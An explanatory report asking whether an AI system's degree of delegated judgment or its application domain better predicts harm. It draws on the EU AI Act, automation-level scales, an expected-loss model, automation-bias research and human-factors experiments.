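# Does the Degree of Judgment Delegated to an AI Model Predict Harm Better than Its Application Domain?

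## Two ways to sort AI systems by risk

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) place strict duties on some systems and few or none on the rest. Most sort systems by application domain, the field in which people use them, such as credit, employment, medicine or policing. A rule that sets a system's legal duties by its domain or by a listed use is a domain-based classification, and the European Union's 2024 AI Act largely works this way. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have sorted automation by degree of delegation since the 1970s. This is how much of a judgment the machine performs, from gathering information to acting on it, without a person deciding afresh. The choice between the two criteria matters because a law based on the weaker predictor of harm will burden harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

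The two criteria can give very different results, as a credit score and a chatbot show. Suppose a bank uses a model to calculate a credit score from an applicant's income and payment history. A loan officer sees the score but may ignore it when deciding on the loan. Suppose also that someone describes their chest pain to a general-purpose chatbot, which replies that a strained muscle is the likely cause and that rest should help. The person then stays at home.

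The AI Act classifies the credit model as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a nearly identical example, a numerical score that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. The chatbot is not high-risk under the Act's list of high-risk uses, because its provider does not intend it for any of them. *Risk levels*, a public guide to the Act from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts most chatbots in a "limited risk" tier, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. A chatbot that its maker sells as a medical device can fall under the Act's separate route for regulated products, but a general assistant whose users ask about their health usually stays outside it.

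Ranking the two systems by delegated judgment reverses their order. The credit-scoring system does one step of the lending decision, analyzing the applicant's data, and a trained officer does the rest. The chatbot analyzes the symptoms and decides what to do about them, and nobody with medical training reviews the case before the user acts.

### Sorting by delegation

The best-known scale of delegation comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, with their manipulators and sensors. The operator of such a vehicle can leave more or less of the work to a computer, and the two engineers set out ten ways of dividing it. In paraphrase:

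1. The person does the whole job, up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it.
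7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and determines whether to report.

Control does not shift evenly across the levels. Up to level 4, the person chooses the action. At level 5 the system needs the person's consent to act, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action. From level 7 up, the person can only find out what the system has already done. On paper, the chatbot that advises rest is at level 3 or 4 at most.

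Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes this remark in a 2020 text on the STS Roundtable website. Shneiderman himself objects that a one-dimensional scale fits only situations in which more automation must mean less human control.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered part of this criticism by separating the stage of automation, meaning the part of the task that is automated, from the level. They distinguished four stages, all of which occur in hospital care. A monitor that draws a nurse's attention to an abnormal reading automates the acquisition of information. Software that combines the patient's symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. A program that recommends a treatment automates the choice of action, and an infusion pump that delivers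 the drug by itself automates execution. The level can vary almost independently from stage to stage, so a hospital might automate diagnosis completely and leave treatment to the physician, or do the reverse.

Human factors researchers combine stage and level into a single measure, the degree of automation, which rises with later stages and with higher levels within a stage. The measure can be used to rank systems but not to tell how far apart they are, and it cannot rank some pairs at all. For example, one system might make a diagnosis on its own but recommend no treatment, while another leaves the diagnosis to the physician and offers a shortlist of drugs. The first has a higher level of automation, but the second acts at a later stage, so the measure does not determine which is more automated. A regulator who wanted to rank every AI system by delegation would often meet such pairs.

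The best-known delegation scale is for road vehicles. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels by who performs which part of driving. The table condenses its definitions.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when the system fails or reaches its limits |
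|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System |

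Levels 1 to 4 apply within stated operating conditions, such as a type of road or a range of speeds, while a level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. Those conditions matter a good deal for harm. The level specifies how the driver and the system divide the work but not how fast the car travels, so SAE International gives both automated valet parking and sustained motorway driving as examples of level 4.

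Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the US Department of Transportation adopted this scale in policy guidance in 2016 and made manufacturers responsible for determining the level of their own vehicles, subject to review by the federal road safety agency. Sorting by delegation is therefore workable in law, at least within a single domain where everyone agrees on what the task is.

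AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, have no such fixed task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the role that remains for the user. The paper's worked example keeps the model, tools, computer and request constant. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

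A user acting as an operator plans the research, and the agent helps on request with search queries, summaries and code completions. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some tasks (such as the data analysis), hands over others, and can take control of the agent's work at any moment. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work and asks which literature deserves a closer look. The consultant can pause the agent or request changes but can't take direct control. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent, for instance at a login screen. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

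Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and operating environment, because the same agent can fit all five roles. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends on the tools available to the agent. An agent that runs in the background all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The calculator agent would rank near the top of a delegation scale but could do very little damage, so predicting harm from an agent's autonomy level also requires at least some account of what the agent can access.

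### Sorting by domain

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment and worker management; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only a short list of uses counts as high-risk. For employment, these include filtering job applications and allocating tasks based on personal traits. For essential services, they include deciding on public benefits, scoring individuals' credit, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritizing emergency calls.

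A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. The European Commission calls the presence of a listed use "the only relevant determinant" and infers that human involvement has no effect on the classification. A provider cannot lower a system's class simply by requiring a person to sign off on its output, although exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks take some account of how work is divided between people and the system. As a result, systems with very different degrees of delegation share a class. For example, the list includes both a tool that helps a judge research the law and a system that revokes a family's benefits.

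The Commission reasons that a credit score often determines whether someone gets a loan, a flat, an electricity contract or a telephone, and that a discriminatory score can shut people out of all of them. The rule therefore covers a score even when a credit agency produces it and another firm makes the decision. It does not cover scoring companies, or scoring individuals solely for margin trading, a holiday loan or a premium credit card, because less is at stake for the individual. The software and the loan officer's freedom to ignore the score might be identical in the covered and exempt cases, so the degree of delegation alone could not distinguish them.

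The main advantage of sorting this way is that lawmakers can judge the stakes before any particular system exists. They already know that losing a mortgage, a job or an asylum claim is serious, and which rights are involved, so they need no data on how the software performs or how its users behave. Providers benefit too, because they have to classify a system before they put it on the market, when nobody has used it yet, and they can do this by comparing its intended purpose with a list. The same list applies in every member state, and it leaves out the many systems that work in a sensitive area without performing a listed use.

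A closed list can leave out harmful uses. The Commission may add new uses only within the eight existing areas, according to the text of Article 7 reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. A harmful use outside those areas could not be added without new legislation. General-purpose systems also fit the scheme poorly, because people choose what to use them for.

Sorting systems by delegation addresses two weaknesses of sorting them by a list of domains. First, it can cover fields that no legislator thought of. An erroneous score hurts an applicant only if somebody acts on it, and the chance that somebody catches the error first ought to matter in any field. Second, developers can change how much they delegate. A lender cannot take lending out of the credit domain, but the developer of an agent can make it consult the user before every action, and would have a reason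 to do so if the law rewarded it.

However, a system's degree of delegation is hard to determine, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. Lassiter and Bent (2026) find in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still lacks a standard definition. OpenAI emphasizes completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools. They count autonomy as only one of five dimensions that make a system more or less agent-like. A shared definition might come with time, but a harder problem is that work can be divided between people and an AI system differently in practice than on paper.

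### Nominal and effective delegation

SAE International bases a vehicle's level on its design and the instructions for its user, and holds that nobody can determine the level by observation. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat while a level 3 feature is running remains the "fallback-ready user", who is supposed to take over on request. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4, rather than dropping to level 2, when a test driver supervises it on the road. This makes sense for engineers, since a car's level would otherwise change whenever the driver looked at a phone. But it means the level doesn't reflect whether the user is awake, which matters for predicting crashes.

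The SAE levels describe nominal delegation, the division of work between person and model specified by the design, the manual or the law. Effective delegation is the division that occurs in practice. The two differ largely because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow automated advice without adequate checking. This bias can lead a physician to prescribe the wrong drug because the software recommended it (an error of commission) or to overlook a dangerous laboratory value because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

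How often people agree with a model is a poor measure of effective delegation, because a careful and independent judge will also agree with a model that is usually right. Careful and passive judges differ in what they do when the model is wrong. Suppose a credit model judges 100 applications and gets 10 of them wrong, and two loan officers each follow it in 92 cases. The bank's manual gives both officers full discretion. The first accepts all 90 correct outputs and 2 of the wrong ones, and corrects the other 8. The second accepts 82 correct outputs and all 10 wrong ones, so all 8 of this officer's overrides are mistakes. The officers' agreement rates are identical, but their catch rates, the shares of the model's errors that they detect and correct, are 80 per cent and zero.

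Feng and colleagues see the same danger in the approver's role, since users who lose interest may approve actions without reviewing them. They leave open how designers could prevent this. They also point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries much the same risk as one that can do so alone, although it is one autonomy level lower. If approval takes only a click, an agent that needs consent may differ very little in practice from a fully autonomous one.

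The opening comparison depends on this distinction too. The chatbot ranks above the credit score in delegation because its user follows the advice, while the loan officer weighs the score. The gap would largely close if the officer approved whatever the score favoured. The order would reverse if the chatbot's user were sceptical and called a doctor before acting. Neither change would appear in the product's documentation or alter its class under Annex III.

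### What it means to predict harm

A criterion predicts harm if it ranks systems roughly by the harm they go on to cause. That ranking depends on how harm is measured. The AI Act, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and each criterion may well relate to a different part of that definition. Delegation most directly affects probability, because it changes the chance that an error reaches somebody. Domain affects severity, since a wrong refusal of asylum harms a person far more than a wrong film recommendation. Either criterion could therefore predict one well and the other badly.

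Total harm depends on how much a system is used as well as how often it causes harm. A tool that harms one in 10,000 of its million users harms 100 people, while a tool that harms one in 100 of its thousand users harms 10. This complicates any comparison between a lender's scoring model and a chatbot with a very large number of users. A count of incidents cannot show which system is more dangerous to an individual unless the number of uses is also known.

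Harm can also be measured against what would have happened without the system. A credit model that nobody checks may pass on all its errors and still treat applicants better than the loan officers it replaced, if those officers made more errors. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users can make an agent's work worse by intervening when the material is too complex for them to follow. On this measure, more delegation might go with less harm, but the result depends on the alternative chosen for comparison. That choice is fairly clear for the credit model, but a person with chest pain might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web, or had no advice at all.

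## What a model of expected harm says about delegation and domain

The AI Act's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the probability in two, so that an error and the harm it may lead to have separate terms. Their formula for the expected loss from one decision is:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

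P(F) is the probability that the system fails, for example by giving an applicant the wrong credit score. P(H | F, A) is the propagation probability, the chance that a failure causes harm given a level of automation A between 0 and 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm when harm occurs.

A decision that harms nobody adds nothing to the expected loss, so the expected loss is the probability of harm times its average severity. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm never occurs without a failure. The probability of harm is then the probability of failure, P(F), times the propagation probability, which is the chance that a failure leads to harm. They also assume that P(F) is the same at every level of automation. This would be roughly true if one team built and tested the model and another team later decided how much to delegate to it.

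Under these assumptions, delegation changes the expected loss only through the second factor. Srivastava and Sah describe the third factor as the stakes of the decision domain, so delegation and domain correspond to different factors. Neither accounts for the first factor. Two models can share a domain and a degree of delegation, but if one errs once in 10 cases and the other once in 1,000, the first has 100 times the expected loss.

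Domain affects the second factor as well as the third, so the separation is less clean than it looks. Srivastava and Sah prove that the propagation probability equals the chance that a failed output is carried out, provided that carrying it out always causes harm. The result is useful because a firm can log how often, and how quickly, its staff block wrong outputs. But the condition does not always hold, since a bank that wrongly approves a loan loses nothing if the borrower repays. Whether an error does harm depends partly on how easily people can undo it, which varies by domain. Srivastava and Sah therefore expect automation to raise losses more steeply in surgical robotics than in content recommendation.

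### Scoring the level of automation

Srivastava and Sah score automation on three dimensions. Decision authority is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's decision and 1 if the system decides. The second score rises from 0 to 1 as people become less able to override the system, and the third rises from 0 to 1 as they become slower to detect its failures. The level of automation, A, is the highest of the three.

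They take the maximum because a single gap can be enough to let an error through. Suppose a bank has an officer approve every loan (0.5) and lets officers reverse any decision (0.1), but looks for errors only once a year (0.9). The maximum is 0.9, while the average is 0.5 and would hide the slow detection. The drawback is that A barely responds to changes in the other two scores. Lowering the override score to zero would leave A at 0.9, and abolishing the approval step would not raise it much, even if the system then decided alone.

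Detection speed is also an odd measure of delegation. A mortgage granted in error may go unnoticed until the borrower defaults years later, whether an officer or a model granted it. Under the maximum rule, a lender whose officers decide everything by hand could therefore score close to 1. Decision authority, by contrast, can understate delegation. It records only nominal delegation, so an officer who approves files unread still gets the usual 0.5.

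Srivastava and Sah most want to estimate the elasticity of loss, the percentage by which expected loss rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Estimating it requires a scale with meaningful distances between systems, which the human factors measure of degree of automation does not provide.

### A lender with 1,000 applications a month

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month. The model fails in 3 per cent of cases, or 30 a month, and each harm costs $50,000. In a highly automated pipeline, 85 per cent of failures pass through without anyone intervening, causing 25.5 harms and a monthly loss of $1.275 million. If human reviewers instead catch 85 per cent of the failures, 4.5 harms remain and the loss falls to $225,000. The reviewers cost $100,000 a month in this example, so the lender comes out $950,000 ahead.

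The result depends heavily on the catch rate. In the table, everything else stays constant and only the reviewers can stop a failure.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Harms per month | Monthly loss | Saving compared with the automated pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.5 | $225,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 50% | 15 | $750,000 | $525,000 |
| 20% | 24 | $1,200,000 | $75,000 |

At a catch rate of 20 per cent, the reviewers cost more than they save, and they break even at about 22 per cent. The manual would describe the same review process in all three rows, so nominal delegation is a poor guide to the second factor unless somebody has measured the catch rate, as researchers do in trials that give clinicians wrong advice.

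Reviewers may well fall short of 85 per cent, because in the example they see only approvals above $10,000 and never see an applicant whom the model wrongly refused. They could catch 85 per cent of all failures only if at least that share were loans above that amount approved in error.

Rare errors are also hard to spot. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of those on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority is usually wrong when its members are wrong more often than right.

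The lender's failures are rarer still, at 3 per cent. The students were not professionals and were not checking a model's work, so their figure does not apply directly to the lender. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security screeners also tend to miss rare targets, and that researchers have found the effect hard to reduce.

A heavier workload can lower the catch rate even if the rules stay the same. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models a review office whose load is the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load exceeds the hours available, reviewers skip or skim items. Two loan reviewers with 300 working hours a month between them have 18 minutes for each of 1,000 applications, but only 9 if applications double. The model is uncalibrated and concerns fields where anyone can submit, such as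 patent examination, but it draws on evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less often valid.

The $50,000 consists of regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to the lender's reputation, so an applicant's loss counts only if it eventually costs the lender money. Measured this way, severity would be lower in a country that rarely enforces its lending laws, even though a wrongful refusal would hurt the applicant just as much.

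### Which factor varies more

When several factors are multiplied, the one with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest values affects the ranking most. In the credit example, the propagation probability runs from 0.15 to 0.85, a ratio of about 5.7. Severity can vary far more between domains. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) mentions a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. Someone who loses a home through a wrong decision could easily lose 1,000 times as much.

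Four invented systems, each with a failure rate of 3 per cent, show the effect.

| System | Propagation probability | Severity | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, reviewed | 0.15 | $400 | $1.80 |
| Low stakes, automated | 0.85 | $400 | $10.20 |
| High stakes, reviewed | 0.15 | $400,000 | $1,800 |
| High stakes, automated | 0.85 | $400,000 | $10,200 |

On these figures, domain predicts harm better than delegation across domains. Sorting by domain correctly ranks both high-stakes systems above both low-stakes ones, but sorting by delegation ranks the automated low-stakes system above the reviewed high-stakes one, whose expected loss is about 176 times greater. Within either domain, delegation predicts better because it ranks the two systems correctly, while their domain label is the same.

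The advantage of domain disappears when the stakes are closer together. An automated system with a severity of $50,000 has an expected loss of $1,275 per use, while a reviewed system with a severity of $200,000 has an expected loss of $900. Delegation therefore ranks the two systems correctly despite the fourfold difference in stakes. Delegation would also matter more if some controls worked much better than the reviewers in the example. A software limit that blocked 999 errors in 1,000 would lower the propagation probability from 0.85 to 0.001, a factor of 850.

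Domain labels are only a proxy for severity, which is why the Commission exempts premium credit cards. A label is less informative about a particular system when severity varies more within the domain.

Severities may not be comparable by ratio. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act considered effects on fundamental rights impossible to express in money, and they suggest ranking such harms instead. A ranking can establish that a wrong refusal of asylum is worse than a wrong refusal of a loan, but not whether it is more than 5.7 times worse, and the comparison between the two criteria depends on that ratio. For extreme pairs, such as asylum and film recommendations, few people would need the number.

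Firms' own choices also affect how delegation relates to harm. Srivastava and Sah derive the level of automation that minimizes a firm's total costs, and find that it falls as severity rises. If every firm followed this rule, automated systems would be concentrated in low-stakes uses and reviewed systems in high-stakes ones. Only the two middle rows of the table would exist, and the more delegated system would be safer. But firms do not bear all the harm they cause, so the pattern may be much weaker or even reversed. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether more automated systems tend to end up in higher-stakes domains.

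### When one factor changes another

The formula is easiest to use if a firm can change one factor without affecting the others. Several models of human checking suggest that it often can't. Dell'Acqua made an early version of this argument in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI-written draft until the remaining risk of an error no longer justifies another minute. Each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but causes a loss equivalent to 600 minutes of work if it escapes. The worker then lets an error through in about 0.85 per cent of drafts, whether the model errs in 10 per cent of them or in 2 per cent. Of the model's errors, 8.5 per cent escape in the first case and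 42 per cent in the second. The more accurate model saves checking time but prevents no harm until its own error rate drops below 0.85 per cent.

The same model implies that a domain's stakes would predict almost nothing about expected harm. If an escaped error causes a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the worker checks for longer and lets through about a tenth as many errors, so the expected loss from escaped errors stays at roughly 5 minutes per draft. This assumes that the worker weighs the harm as if it were their own and knows how often the AI errs. A loan officer doesn't suffer the applicant's loss, which is a good reason to expect domain to still matter in practice.

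A worker who believes an AI model's error rate is a tenth of what it is can let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was given a rate ten times too low, 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. People may well react differently.

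Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model reviewers who work for pay. The final output is wrong if the AI model errs, which happens with probability p, and the reviewer misses the error. A reviewer who earns a fixed sum per correct output gains from effort only when the AI model has erred. To sustain a given level of effort, the employer must therefore offer pay that grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Reducing the AI model's error rate from 3 to 0.3 per cent raises this minimum tenfold. More elaborate payment rules based on accuracy slow this growth but do not stop it. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects, so that the incentive no longer depends on how often the AI model errs.

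The one real incident that Srivastava and Sah analyse shows a different kind of dependence. It involved an automated order router, running ordinary software, at the US broker Knight Capital in August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and defective old code on that server kept sending orders to the market after customers' requests had been filled. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

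Srivastava and Sah infer from a loss of $440 million, a maximum exposure of $500 million and a propagation probability of 0.9 that the failure was about 98 per cent likely. A single loss can't establish that, because the same arithmetic would make almost any disaster look nearly certain beforehand. They then estimate that better oversight, including a switch to halt trading within five minutes, would have reduced the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing to $45 million. So even on their assumed figures, lowering the failure rate helps more than lowering the level of automation.

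The SEC order also suggests that automation affects severity, warning that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A clerk making the same mistake by hand could not have repeated it millions of times in one morning. Delegation therefore affects the third factor too, at least where a system can act repeatedly before anyone stops it.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The main risk monitor raised no automatic alerts, so someone had to notice the problem. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. Knight also had no automatic limit to stop orders once the firm's exposure grew too large. Automating that decision would probably have reduced the harm, so more delegation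 does not always raise the propagation probability.

### Harm that the formula leaves out

Nine months later, Srivastava (2026) published a solo revision of the framework, *R-BED*. It lets the failure rate vary with how an organization sets up the system, and adds two routes to harm that involve no failure. One is misuse, and the other is a system that works as intended but still hurts people, as when an accurate credit score keeps someone with an old debt from renting a flat. A reviewer looking for errors will find none in such a case, so the catch rate is irrelevant, but the stakes of the domain still matter.

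The original formula also has no term for the harm that people cause without the system. Srivastava's revision subtracts the loss under a stated alternative, so the result can be negative. Suppose the lender's officers, working without a model, made 40 harmful errors a month at $50,000 each. Those errors would cost $2 million a month, and even the highly automated pipeline would cost $725,000 less.

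Reviewers can also do harm in the reviewed pipeline by overruling the model when it is right. The lender's model is right in 970 cases a month. If reviewers wrongly overruled 2 per cent of those, they would add about 19 errors, which at $50,000 each would cost $970,000. That would cancel most of the $1.05 million that the reviewers save by catching 85 per cent of failures. Srivastava now gives credit for human oversight only if somebody has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload, and counts needless interventions along with missed errors.

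The average loss can also be low when a catastrophe is possible. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has an expected cost of $1,000, which is less than the automated credit pipeline's $1,275 per decision, but few regulators would treat the two alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity implicitly comes first under the AI Act, and that probability matters only once the stakes are high enough. A regulator who reasons this way has reason to start with domain even where delegation predicts the average loss better.

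The choice of event matters as much as the choice of average. In the reviewed credit pipeline, each application has a 0.45 per cent chance of ending in harm. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the month's 1,000 applications ends in harm is about 99 per cent. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a company could choose whichever figure puts its system in a lower risk class.

Nobody has yet tested the formula against data. Srivastava and Sah leave that to future work, which would need records of both harms and how often the systems were used. Their main prediction is that more automated systems will be more likely to cause harm once researchers control for domain and severity. Confirming it would show that delegation matters among systems with similar stakes, but not that it predicts harm better than domain, because the test holds domain constant.

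## Laboratory and simulator experiments on degree of automation

Since the early 1990s, human factors researchers have run experiments closely related to Srivastava and Sah's main prediction. They give participants the same task with more or less of it automated, then measure how well people perform when the automation works and when it fails. If people cope worse with the failures of a more automated system, more of those failures should cause harm, so the propagation probability should rise with delegation.

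In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis to test the lumberjack effect. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, sums up the effect as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". On this view, a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces the operator's workload while the automation works, but does more damage when it fails.

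### Eighteen experiments on one scale

Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the versions of each task by degree of automation, giving unaided work a 0 and the automated versions ranks from 1 upwards. The measure could rank every pair they compared. They then ranked the same versions by how well people performed. Two versions shared a performance rank unless the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them.

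Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If an aid has three versions and performance improves with every step of automation, the rankings agree on all three pairs and tau is 1. If the two most automated versions swap places in performance, the rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 0.33. A complete reversal gives −1. The table shows the average tau across experiments. Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

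| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The benefit for routine work is well supported. The costs are less certain because the tests were one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. In two-tailed tests, the results for breakdowns and situation awareness would have p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10, so they would also be non-significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

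Tau also measures only how consistently performance changes with automation. A 2 per cent drop and a 50 per cent drop count the same if both are significant. Onnasch and her colleagues settled for ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

Most failures of AI models also differ from the breakdowns in these experiments, where the automation stopped and the operator had to take over by hand. A credit model that fails usually produces a wrong score that looks like any other score, rather than stopping. The meta-analysis grouped people's acceptance of wrong output with questionnaires and tests of what operators knew, all as measures of situation awareness, so none of its averages shows how often people caught wrong output.

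### The boundary at action selection

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects actions. The trade-off was much steeper in this group, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation, so they are ready to take over. They advised designers who worry about whether people can take over from the automation to leave them some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

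A regulator could use such a boundary in any field to separate software that summarizes an applicant's finances from software that recommends a refusal. But the evidence for a sharp drop at this point is weak. The researchers looked for the boundary only after seeing the data, and the figure of −0.90 is the average of just two experiments, both from Manzey's group in Berlin. Without those two, the average for experiments on breakdowns shrinks from −0.34 to about −0.17 across the remaining seven.

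In one of the two studies, the drop came one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range until a valve leaked or a sensor failed, and the student then had to find the fault and order the repair. Some students worked unaided. Others received an automatic diagnosis, a diagnosis with a list of actions, or an aid that also carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. When the aids later broke down, only the students who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual work, so the drop came between recommending actions and carrying them out.

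Automation bias did not depend on the degree of automation in this experiment, but other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review did find a link. Sarter and Schroeder tested airline pilots with two aids for icing in flight. One identified whether ice was forming on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated military command decisions. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, people coped better with a breakdown after using an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret.

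Acceptance of wrong advice also varies widely between groups who use much the same aid. In two earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, an aid diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. When its diagnosis was wrong, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 per cent in the other. Effective delegation therefore differed between the experiments even though nominal delegation was almost identical. Most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not fully checked it, and people who had seen the aid fail during training checked more.

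Manzey and colleagues found that some participants missed the aid's errors even when they checked. They opened the readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them, or looked at them without taking them in. A rule that requires a loan officer to open the file before approving the model's decision could fail in the same way.

### Experts in realistic simulators

The students in these experiments had usually learned the task a few hours earlier. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. They accept that the meta-analysis may predict performance in simple work but object to applying it to complex work such as running a power station. The table gives the tau values for those four experiments and for a fifth that they added from a nuclear plant simulator.

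| Participants and task | Routine performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task, routing unmanned aircraft | −0.82 | 0 |
| Military personnel, supervising several unmanned aircraft | 0 | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, detecting conflicts between aircraft | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, responding to icing | 1 | Not recorded |
| Licensed nuclear operators, following plant procedures | Not measured | 1 |

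The zeros are weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than they appear. A zero means that no difference between degrees of automation reached significance, which is unsurprising in small experiments. The routing experiment had six participants, and the one on supervising several aircraft had three for each degree of automation. The table also leaves out the most relevant result from the pilots, which is how they handled wrong advice, because the meta-analysis recorded only their routine performance. That result came from experts in a realistic simulator and supports the trade-off.

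The nuclear experiment is the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which models the whole plant. The crews worked through procedures by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a computerized procedure system. During the test a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to notice this and close a block valve. According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have handled the fault worse. They found no such effect, and no effect on workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction.

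Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The valve failed, but the procedure system never broke down or gave wrong advice, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also criticized the measure of situation awareness, which had operators rate the importance of various readings after the scenario ended, because an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show how routine performance traded off against performance in a failure. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a difference.

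The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues thought this finding deserved more weight. They conceded that the meta-analysis included few real operators and considered its relevance to complex workplaces an open question.

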